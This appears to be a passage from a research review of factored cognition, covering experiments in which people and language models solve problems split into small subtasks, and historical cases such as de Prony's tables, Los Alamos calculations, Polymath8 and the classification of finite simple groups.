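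A developer in one of these groups saw a single function, with a description of what it should do and the code written for it so far. The task was to find something in the description that the code didn't do yet, write a test for it and make the code pass the test, all within 15 minutes. In other tasks, the developer reviewed somebody else's contribution and accepted or rejected it. The developers could ask one another questions, but they couldn't see the rest of the program.

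Everyone had 205 minutes. Aghayi and LaToza then checked the results against 39 behaviours the software was supposed to have. A developer working alone got about five right on average, and a group of seven got about 30. Each group member therefore produced about 1.2 correct behaviours per hour, compared with 1.6 for a developer working alone. This is a much smaller loss than in the reading sessions. Four reviewers who didn't know which method had produced the code rated both methods' results about equal in quality.

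Group members also finished their first task sooner, in 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 for developers who worked alone. Much of this difference is due to the size of the tasks, because a group member's first task produced about seven lines of code and a solo developer's about 51. But the solo developers also had to spend time finding their way around a 2,035-line program, most of which the group members never saw.

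Coordination still took a lot of effort. The developers in the groups rejected about 40% of the contributions they reviewed, and only 54% of the code they submitted remained at the end. They spent about 40% of their time on things other than their tasks, such as answering questions, reading updates and switching between functions. Only two groups took part, and the study had no conventional team of seven to compare them with.

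The most important difference from the relay is that somebody had already planned the work. Aghayi and LaToza had divided the software into nine functions and described what each should do, including how to handle particular errors. The developers who worked alone also had these descriptions, but only the groups were given the exact inputs and outputs of each function. The results don't include the time this preparation took. In an industrial project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing requirements and preparing a design, which six workers then turned into a web application in four weeks.

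The experiment therefore supports the claim that many workers can carry out a good plan without seeing all of it. It doesn't test whether they could have made the plan, and Harth thought planning might be most of the work. Aghayi and LaToza also left open whether the method would work for maintaining software, where the first problem is often finding the faulty function.

### How much the failures count

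One critic of factored cognition thought that anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted how the relay would go. A participant told the critic that players spent most of their turns catching up and repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If some of the four successes came about this way, they show that a fast programmer could solve the problem alone, and they aren't evidence that decomposition works. But this is a second-hand account of a few games.

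Another critic, an engineer, agreed that ten people can design a better device than one, but said this depends on their constantly explaining things to one another. For example, the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

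Rohin Shah, who had summarized the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, also expected the relay to do badly before anyone had played. For a harder Project Euler problem that might take one person five hours, he guessed that a relay would need over 50 times as long, or more than 1,500 turns, unless one of the players was an expert who could solve it in ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, but he could still imagine the fifth player working out the solution and ignoring what the first four had written.

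Shah nevertheless disagreed with the critics about what the failures mean. He did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and he doubted that Ought had expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about making the trees larger by reusing earlier answers and automating some of the splitting. Shah thought Ought had chosen tests whose success would help make a case for safety but whose failure wouldn't show that factored cognition couldn't work.

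How much a failed test should lower your confidence in factored cognition depends on how likely you thought success was if the idea is right. Suppose you start out 50% confident and are sure the test will fail if the idea is wrong. If you thought the test had only a 10% chance of succeeding even if the idea is right, a failure should lower your confidence to 47%. If you thought the chance was 80%, your confidence should fall to 17%.

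Shah's defence is reasonable, since Ought's trees were tiny compared with the ones in Christiano's proposal. But if only enormous trees are a fair test, experiments with people can't settle the question as he and Christiano had hoped, because nobody can recruit a million participants.

The critics would reply that companies provide evidence about large groups. Shah thought companies were a poor comparison. Workers who are all copies of one model have the same aims, and people need to work out an elaborate procedure for them only once. After 100 rounds of training in which each worker can ask two subquestions, the model would also approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any company employs.

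The first critic accepted the point about procedures but thought somebody should test it on people. The critic was less impressed by the rest, because start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing still had plenty of trouble coordinating, and larger organisations usually have more. Sharing people's aims isn't enough to know how much your request will burden them. For example, during the pandemic, one group of housemates who trusted one another spent hours each week negotiating which risks people could take. They saved most of that time by putting a price on each small risk of infection.

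All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Project Euler could confirm a solution immediately, experts had read each review in full, and Aghayi and LaToza had a list of 39 things to check. The organisers needed known answers to score the results, but using them removes much of what makes discovery hard. The participants knew that a solution existed and that somebody had already stated the problem in a form that led to it.

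The relay players had to find a mathematical idea that was new to them, so a relay can test discovery on a small scale. But to test the claim that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, you would have to question the players afterwards, not just count the solved problems, and find a solution whose main idea none of them could explain. The Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work together online on unsolved problems, don't provide this test either, because anyone taking part can read the whole discussion.

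## Experiments in which language models worked on fragments

Researchers can call a language model a million times, far more than the number of people they could recruit for an experiment. Like one of Ought's workers, the model remembers nothing from one call to the next. Experiments with models can therefore use much larger trees than Ought's, and all the workers can be copies of one model, as Christiano proposed.

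It matters a great deal who chose the split. With a supplied split, the experimenters divide the task, as Aghayi and LaToza did for their programmers, and the model only does the pieces. With a discovered split, the model also has to decide what the pieces are.

### Nested sums and long books

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran an early test on OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had to evaluate expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, working from the inside out. In one version, ten worked examples showed every intermediate step, and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps before answering. In the other, the examples showed only problems and answers. The depth of an expression is roughly the number of nested operations that must be done in order. With steps, GPT-3 got 66% right at depth one, 39% at depth two and 17% at depth three. Without steps, it got 15%, 4% and 2%.

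Writing more text also gives a model more computation, so EleutherAI tried padding the direct version with spaces to the same length. The padding did not help, which suggests that the content of the steps made the difference. But the steps became unreliable as the expressions grew. At depth three, 46% of the answers had unbalanced brackets, the wrong number of steps or a similar fault.

In this test, a single run of GPT-3 wrote all the steps and could see everything it had written. A second test used separate calls. Each function was defined using two values of a simpler one, and GPT-3 had to list the values it needed, get them from further calls and combine them. GPT-3 got 22%, 5.7% and 0.9% right at the three depths, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when it answered directly. The published example of the prompt contains arithmetic errors, such as 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 = 35 + 38, which probably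 lowered its scores.

The examples in both tests showed GPT-3 how to split the problem. EleutherAI also tried multiple-choice word problems, where the model had to work out which calculations to do. Each problem had five options, and GPT-3 got 21% to 22% right even after seeing worked solutions, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI attributed this partly to messy data and partly to the difficulty of turning the words into a calculation.

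These scores are long out of date. Writing out steps is now standard practice, and small models from 2025 can do some simple steps with about one mistake in a thousand.

In 2021, OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarize whole novels, using a method the model was given for splitting up the task. It summarized short sections, then summarized the summaries until only one was left. Any such method may drop a detail that seems unimportant in chapter two but that the ending depends on.

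*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) shows how much summaries can lose. GPT-5 had to answer questions by combining evidence from 1,000 documents, which together were far too long to read at once. It got 70.5% right when it read summaries made along the way, and 88% when it wrote code to search the original documents, which were kept in storage. Some of this gap may be because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

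### A million moves of one disk

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports what is probably the most impressive success with a supplied split. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Models that tried to solve the puzzle in one go usually managed five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

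The researchers, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, assigned each worker a single move. The worker saw the rules, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returned the next move and the resulting position. It needed no other history.

For each move, the system polled workers until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If workers get one move in 1,000 wrong and their mistakes are independent, the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%.

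The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The researchers had noticed that workers tended to write longer answers when their reasoning went wrong. About a tenth of the answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two workers both made a mistake, which voting handles badly.

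The system made every move correctly, though move 10,241 needed 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of a peg with disk 14 at the bottom, and several workers read the list of disks in reverse, took disk 14 to be on top, and tried to put disk 13 on it. Nobody knows why this position confused the workers so much more than others.

Each worker's instructions also contained the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous worker had not moved the smallest disk, the next worker was to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next worker was to make the only legal move of another disk. This rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and the workers only had to apply it.

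The researchers deliberately gave the models the strategy so they could study how well models execute a plan, separately from the insight needed to make one. They mention that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so a model could probably have supplied it. The puzzle is famous, though, and people have published solutions to it for over a century.

Weak workers can evidently be enough when the plan is good. The workers were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and the researchers estimated that reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more with no benefit. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on workers too weak to do harm, but it doesn't settle who makes the plan.

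In a smaller experiment, the same researchers let the model choose the split. Some copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to five levels down. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model found the splits itself, but schools already teach children to split multiplication problems. The researchers ask whether there are important problems for which a good split doesn't exist or would take too much computation to find.

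### Letting the model choose the pieces

Zhang and colleagues tested discovered splits on a wider range of problems. Their system holds the text of the task in a programming environment, and the planner model initially sees little more than the text's length and first few words. The planner writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls along with a question. The code can store and combine the answers, so the planner doesn't have to read them all. In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the planner and GPT-5-mini did the subtasks.

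The system helped most when the answer depended on nearly everything in the text. In one test, GPT-5 had to compare the entries in a list with one another and report those that met a condition. The list was about 32,000 tokens long, well within the 272,000 that GPT-5 can read at once, but GPT-5 alone scored only 0.1 out of 100. With the programming environment and no helpers, it scored 43.9. With helpers it scored 58.0, and when helpers could have their own helpers, down to a third level, it scored 76.0.

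Adding levels of helpers did not always improve scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on a similar test with one level and 26.0 with two. It often made syntax errors in its code, and so did helpers that wrote code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and "token explosions" in a rerun of the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.

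Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of difficult problems made up of subproblems that depend on one another. They compared its results when it answered alone, when it used the system and chose its own split, and when it used the system with their hints about how to split such problems.

| Percentage solved | GPT-5.2 alone | Chose its own split | Had hints about splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
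| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse when it had to decide how to split a problem than when it didn't split the problem at all. With hints, it did better than in either of those conditions. The same model did the subtasks with and without hints, so the poor results without them were presumably due to bad planning. In logic and chess, it did very well without hints, although some of that improvement may have come from running code, which GPT-5.2 couldn't do alone.

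This is some of the most direct evidence on Harth's claim that choosing the subproblems is hard, and it mostly supports him. It also suggests that planning can be taught, at least for familiar kinds of problems. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added worked examples of splitting problems to GPT-5's instructions. Its first split and its final answers both improved, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still mattered. A small model's scores also rose by a median of 28% after it was trained on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the system.

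However, people had assembled the hard problems from parts, and a hint about how to split them is possible only because somebody knows how they were put together.

### When several agents beat one

An agent is a language model that works in a series of steps and uses tools such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team:

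- Agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their results together.
- A coordinator chose the subtasks and checked the results.
- Agents discussed the task with one another and tried to agree.
- A coordinator was in charge, but the agents could also talk to one another.

The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much higher or lower the rates were for the best and worst kinds of team.

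| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the 81% improvement in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

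Kim and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the results varied so much. In financial analysis, one agent could look into regulation, another into company filings and a third into the effects on the business, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent did these tasks one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object. A team would assign the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was useful, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and all the agents could already see the inventory.

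This fits Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems quite well. But the explanation came after the results, and a measure Kim and colleagues designed to capture how much steps depend on one another didn't predict those results. Financial analysis (0.41) and Minecraft (0.42) scored almost the same on it. If the researchers couldn't tell in advance which tasks would split well, a planner facing a new problem may not be able to either.

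They did find that adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Two exceptions were office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time but some teams did slightly better, and command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time but teams gained almost nothing. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since each model attempted only 20 software and 20 command-line tasks per kind of team.

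Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. These figures are estimates of wasted effort in the transcripts. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

### Giving one agent the same budget

A team may do better because it does more computation. Kim and colleagues gave single agents more steps to compensate, but by their own figures the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. A single agent allowed more tokens might therefore have achieved some of the improvement in financial analysis. The number of tokens each agent uses can also rise as a team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications together, this number fell until there were about eight agents and then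 rose.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) made a more careful comparison by limiting the total number of tokens that a single agent or a team could use for reasoning. The questions required connecting several facts, such as identifying a person, then their birthplace, then something about that place.

They begin with an argument from information theory. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on after reading it, and *Y* the correct answer. Because the messages depend only on *C*, they can't contain more information about the answer:

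*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

An ideal agent that sees all of *C* can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only *M*. If the messages were the best way to reach the answer, the first agent could write them itself and then do what the second would have done.

This argument applies to an ideal agent. Real models can lose track of details in a long text, and a team that reads it in pieces may then do better, as GPT-5 did with the list of 32,000 tokens. The argument also does not cover how long the ideal agent would take.

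In the experiments, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, except at the smallest budget. That budget was 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela considered too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the average scores across four models and two sets of questions were as follows:

- A single agent got 39.0% right.
- Two agents that criticized each other's answers got 38.0%.
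- A team that did the steps in order and passed messages forward got 37.6%.
- A team that worked on roughly independent subtasks at the same time got 34.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't fit this pattern with a budget of 500 tokens. On one set of questions, the single agent got 60% right, while the pair that criticized each other and the team that worked in sequence both got 66%. Tran and Kiela warn that the budgets may not have been equal in practice, because a single call to Gemini tends to write much less reasoning than its limit allows, so several calls produce more in total.

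In AI safety, the aim of splitting work is to make it easier to check, so how much accuracy is lost matters more than whether the answers improve. Here, splitting the work lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points when workers saw earlier results and by 4.8 when they didn't. That may be an acceptable loss for work that people can check, although the loss could be much larger on a problem that takes thousands of steps instead of four.

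### Training on pieces or on whole problems

People who train a model to do very hard work can show it solutions to the whole problem, many of which will be wrong because nobody can check them reliably, or solutions to easier subtasks, most of which will be right. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared these options using difficult mathematics problems.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to break each problem and its correct solution into two or three subtasks. A typical whole solution had 13 steps, and a typical subtask had six. They then deliberately replaced some of the correct solutions with wrong ones and trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on either the whole problems or the subtasks.

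Training models on whole problems worked better than training them on subtasks, even when far more of the solutions were wrong. Models trained on whole problems with 90% wrong answers scored about 11 percentage points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than models trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers. On several tests, they also outscored models trained on subtasks with no wrong answers.

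A solution with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of good steps. When He and colleagues used wrong solutions from Command-R, a weaker model that made more mistakes in its steps, the trained model's accuracy on MATH fell by 12 points, to below that of a model trained on subtasks.

The comparison also put the model trained only on subtasks at a disadvantage, because he and colleagues tested both models on whole problems. That model had never seen how to put the pieces together, which is the planner's job in factored cognition. The best results on MATH came from training on both kinds of data, with half of the whole solutions and a tenth of the subtask solutions wrong. Using both kinds is closer to the training scheme of Christiano and colleagues, which also uses answers to whole questions.

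Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DAIS*, ran a related experiment on privacy law, the EU's AI Act, medicine and logic. They split a stronger model's reasoning into subtasks and trained small models on both the subtasks and the final answers. Each subtask came with the answers to earlier ones in one version and without them in another.

Training on subtasks helped only when the earlier answers were included. On questions about the AI Act, models trained on final answers alone got 53.1% right. Adding subtasks with the earlier answers raised this to 58.9%, but training on the same subtasks without those answers lowered it to 48.9%, below the models' score before any training. The pattern was the same for privacy law and, by smaller margins, for medicine and logic. Mismatched earlier answers didn't help either, so the benefit came from what the answers contained.

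These results are a reason to make subtasks carefully. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires every subtask to be self-contained, and cutting a piece out of a longer argument isn't enough to make it self-contained. He and colleagues had removed badly defined subtasks, which may be why the remaining ones were useful even without the answers to earlier subtasks.

### Steps that nobody writes down

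Wang and colleagues tested their models by giving them only the original question, without the subtasks or any intermediate answers, and requiring the final answer directly. Training on connected subtasks still made those answers more accurate. This is a small example of the approach Christiano and colleagues described, in which people split a problem to train a model and then discard the split.

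One explanation is that the models learned to do some of the steps internally. Wang and colleagues did not examine this, and the models may have learned something simpler, such as which facts usually decide a case. But if a model can combine two or three steps without writing them down, a subtask that looks small may involve reasoning that nobody sees.

Models differ in how much reasoning they can do when they answer directly. Without writing any steps, GPT-3 got 15% of EleutherAI's simplest expressions right and only 2% of the most deeply nested ones. So GPT-3 could not do much successful reasoning without showing it in a short answer. Anyone who relies on short answers from more capable models would have to repeat this measurement as models improve.

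Suppose a worker has to say whether a company may share some medical records, and answers "no" without giving any reasoning. Someone who knows the law can check the answer by working it out independently, but anyone else needs to see the reasoning. Asking for the steps helps only if they are the ones the model used. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the workers wrote out their reasoning, and its length alone was a useful sign that something had gone wrong, but a one-word answer doesn't provide that sign.

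## How large results in mathematics and engineering were divided

The experiments with people and with language models mostly used problems with known answers. Large projects in mathematics and engineering are messier evidence because nobody ran them as tests, but the people who divided the work usually didn't have the answer, and sometimes didn't know whether they could get one. The useful questions about each project are who chose the split, what each contributor had to know, how people checked the pieces, and where the decisive idea came from.

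### Logarithms by addition

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for his government. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, described the project in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). De Prony took the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators used them to calculate starting numbers. Then 60 to 80 people filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction.

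The squares 100, 121 and 144 show how this works. They differ by 21 and 23, and these differences differ by 2. To get the next square, you add 2 to 23, which gives 25, and then add 25 to 144, which gives 169. You can continue for as long as you like without multiplying anything. Logarithms are less regular, but if you take differences of differences enough times, the results hardly change over a short stretch of the table. Somebody has to work out how many levels of differences to use and how often to start again from a freshly calculated value, but the person doing the additions doesn't need to know what a logarithm is.

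Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the people in the largest group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that these people were usually more accurate than those who knew more. The skilled calculators could check the results without repeating the work. Each stretch of the table should end at the value already calculated for the start of the next, so one comparison tests a long column of additions.

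In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman describes the same kind of division in his work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. His colleague Stanley Frankel had planned a long calculation for IBM punched-card machines that had not arrived yet. To test the plan, they filled a room with women who had mechanical calculators and gave each of them one operation. One woman, for example, only cubed the number on a card and passed the card on. The room worked much faster than when each person did every step, and it matched the speed they had predicted for the machines, although the women, unlike the machines, got tired.

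### What the work was for

When the IBM machines came, the Army supplied technically gifted recruits to run them but did not tell the recruits what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over and got permission to explain that they were calculating the energy of a bomb. In the next three months they finished nine problems, which is nine times the previous rate. They also worked nights without supervision and invented some of the group's programs.

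The explanation probably wasn't the only cause. Frankel had stopped supervising the group because he was absorbed in playing with the machines, so the recruits got a more attentive manager at the same time as they learned the purpose. By then they also had nine months of practice and had begun to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Feynman told the story 30 years later, to entertain an audience. Bethe, in *Meeting and working with Richard Feynman at Los Alamos*, confirms that Feynman led the group, but a note from Los Alamos National Laboratory credits a woman with leading the operation of the machines.

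One of the recruits' inventions is better evidence, because someone who knew only a single operation probably couldn't have thought of it. Near the end of the war, Feynman's group had to finish one problem in about a month. Adding workers couldn't speed it up, because each cycle of calculations needed the results of the previous one, and a mistake normally meant redoing everything from that point. But the recruits noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that. So they recalculated about ten cards from around the mistake while the full deck of 50 continued with the error in it. The small deck took less time per cycle, so it caught up with the full deck, and the recruits then replaced the wrong cards with the corrected ones.

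Feynman's other story is about safety. The plant at Oak Ridge was separating the kind of uranium the bomb needed, and the Army didn't tell most of the staff what the work was for. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb took and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a dangerous reaction needs perhaps a hundredth as much uranium in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger only because he insisted on visiting to sort out some faulty measurements and saw staff wheeling around a tank of uranium solution.

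Feynman inspected the whole plant and found it was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes just across the wall in the next room. An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman refused, because he thought people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them, and the officer's superior relented. The plant's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

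Keeping workers ignorant is one way to make subtasks safe, and at Oak Ridge it presumably made leaks less likely. But it also meant that nobody present where the uranium was handled could recognise the danger.

### One mind for the design

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that the most important quality of a design is conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole design follows the same few ideas. He would rather leave out a good feature than include one that doesn't fit with the rest. He thought a design can have this quality only if it comes from one person or a very small number of people who agree.

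Brooks's main evidence is a mistake of his own. The operating system needed written specifications describing what each part does from the user's point of view. The manager of a team of ten designers said they could write them well in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise have had little to do, and he said they could finish on time with the designers coordinating. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late anyway, and the specifications were much worse. He estimated that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

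This is one manager's judgment of one project, and nobody knows how the ten designers would have done. But Brooks led the project and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own error. His account also fits the programming experiment by Aghayi and LaToza, in which the groups worked from a finished design.

Brooks wanted to separate the design, which decides what the system does, from the implementation, which decides how it does it, and he thought that implementation needed as much creativity as design. Hundreds of people can share the implementation because each of them can see from the design what the neighbouring parts will do. This suggests that a planner can hand out a lot of difficult and inventive work as long as the planner keeps control of the design, which means the planner needs to be very good.

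### From 70 million to 246

Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Until 2013, nobody had proved this even with a larger fixed limit in place of 2. In May of that year Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. His proof combined and modified two existing lines of research.

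Zhang left it to others to lower the limit, and they started almost immediately. One person reduced it to 63,374,611 by replacing a crude estimate, and others brought it below 60 million with small changes. Within weeks, the effort had become the Polymath8 project, which held its discussions publicly on blogs and a wiki. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the participants' recollections under their shared pseudonym.

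The structure of Zhang's proof made the work easy to divide. A pattern such as (0, 2, 6), shifted along the number line, can land on three primes at once, as with 5, 7 and 11 or 11, 13 and 17. The pattern (0, 2, 4) can do this only once, at 3, 5 and 7, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. A pattern is "admissible" if there is no prime that always divides at least one of its shifted numbers. Zhang showed that if an admissible pattern has at least *k* numbers, then infinitely many of its shifts contain at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern. His *k* was 3,500,000, and he had a pattern of that size less than 70 million wide.

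The participants could lower the limit by reducing *k* or by finding a narrower pattern of the same size. Reducing *k* depended on estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. The participants ended up in five loosely connected teams. Two improved different estimates, one combined the estimates, one converted the result into a value of *k*, and one looked for narrow patterns. Terence Tao, who led the project, compared this to a factory production line. When one team improved its part, the next could use the result without going through the reasoning behind it.

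Andrew Sutherland, who worked on narrow patterns, was not an expert in the area and joined because that part was essentially self-contained. Wouter Castryck, on the same team, said he never understood every detail of the proof. The team reduced the limit from 70 million to 4,680 in about three months. The participants were surprised that their combined arguments made a 163-page paper. Tao noted that nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

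Emmanuel Kowalski still had to read the whole draft line by line afterwards and recalculate every number. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. He thought so few errors was exceptionally good, and that a paper of this length could have serious problems if its authors wrote the sections independently without someone like Tao guiding them.

In October, while the participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a limit of 700, which he soon reduced to 600. Maynard hadn't taken part in the project and had meant to avoid closely related work so that he wouldn't compete with it. But while going back through his ideas from several months earlier, he realised how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) describes his proof as much simpler. It didn't need the new estimates of how the primes are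 spread, which had been the most difficult part of both Zhang's proof and the project's work.

The production line understandably missed this, since a team improving an estimate has little reason to ask whether the proof needs the estimate at all. Tao, who had an overview of the argument, was independently reaching similar conclusions. The project then worked with Maynard and lowered the limit to 246, at first mainly by running his calculations faster and on bigger computers.

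### Seven years alone and six referees

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the standard example of a great result by one person. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles worked on the proof for seven years, mostly in secret, before announcing it in June 1993 (Simon Singh, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, 1997).

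Other people had chosen the most important split in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested that any solution to Fermat's equation would produce a very strange elliptic curve. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that such a curve could not be "modular", so it would lack, roughly speaking, a particular kind of hidden symmetry. Proving that every elliptic curve of the relevant type is modular would therefore prove the theorem. Wiles started work on this subtask when he heard about Ribet's result. It was well defined, but most experts thought it was out of reach, and he didn't find a way to divide it among other people.

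Checking the proof was easier to divide. The journal sent the 200-page manuscript to six referees, who took a section each. One of them, Nick Katz, emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow something. Wiles's answers held up until late August, when one failed and it became clear that a crucial step was unproved. Dividing the checking worked, but Katz was a leading expert who spent the summer on his section and could question the author.

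One referee found the gap within a couple of months, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. In early 1994, he brought in his former student Richard Taylor to help. That September, while trying to understand exactly why his method had failed, Wiles saw that the method supplied what was missing from another approach, which he had given up three years earlier. He made the connection because he remembered the earlier approach. If the work had been passed from one researcher to another, someone would have had to write down why that approach had failed, in enough detail for a later researcher to notice the connection.

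### Ten thousand pages and a missing case

No single person could have carried out the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the ones you can't break down further, and they make up all finite groups roughly as primes make up the whole numbers. The classification places every finite simple group in one of a few infinite families or among 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to over 10,000 pages, according to Plus Magazine.

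The plan developed over decades. In 1954, Richard Brauer proposed studying a simple group by choosing an operation that undoes itself when repeated and examining everything in the group that commutes with it. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every simple group except the most elementary has such an operation. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the whole proof. Solomon (1995) recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that no other leading expert expected the proof to be finished that century. Several important parts of the plan were obsolete within months, but it gave younger mathematicians problems to work on. By 1976, a handful of people had claimed all the remaining major pieces.

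The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups could work separately because they divided the problem into cases, according to whether a group was "large" or "small" and "odd" or "even" in certain technical senses. In each case, the author could also assume that every smaller simple group was already on the list. This assumption is valid because an incomplete list would have a smallest missing group, so it is enough to show that no such group exists. An author therefore didn't need to know how anyone else would handle the other cases. But the theorem depends on every case, so a faulty proof of any one of them leaves the theorem unproved.

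Geoff Mason took the "quasithin" groups, which are small and even, and wrote an 800-page typescript. He never published it, partly because he thought somebody would soon do it better with a new method. Between 1976 and 1980, mathematicians working on the classification produced at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints, far more than their colleagues could absorb. Nobody noticed until 1989 that Mason's typescript left out some small subcases. Michael Aschbacher filled that gap in 1992, but the result still wasn't ready to publish. He and Stephen Smith published a full treatment in 2004, in two volumes totaling over 1,200 pages.

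Mathematicians had treated the classification as proved since about 1980. In an extract in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher writes that they found other gaps over those years and closed most of them quickly. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) says that it is impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error.

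The proof of the classification depends on every one of its cases, which is the kind of structure people exploit when they make obfuscated arguments. It probably held up anyway because the mathematicians who wrote it were not trying to hide anything and had methods strong enough to repair most mistakes. There was also separate evidence for the conclusion, since the last of the 26 exceptions was found in 1975 and nobody had found another. Even so, the experts closest to the proof took about nine years to notice that part of it was missing.

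Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started writing a complete second proof in 1982, because the first was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited unpublished articles. They planned about 12 volumes. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon reported in 2018 that seven had appeared and that he hoped to see the rest by 2023. By 2018, work on the second proof had lasted 36 years, longer than the 30 years usually given for the first.

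### Twenty-two million small questions

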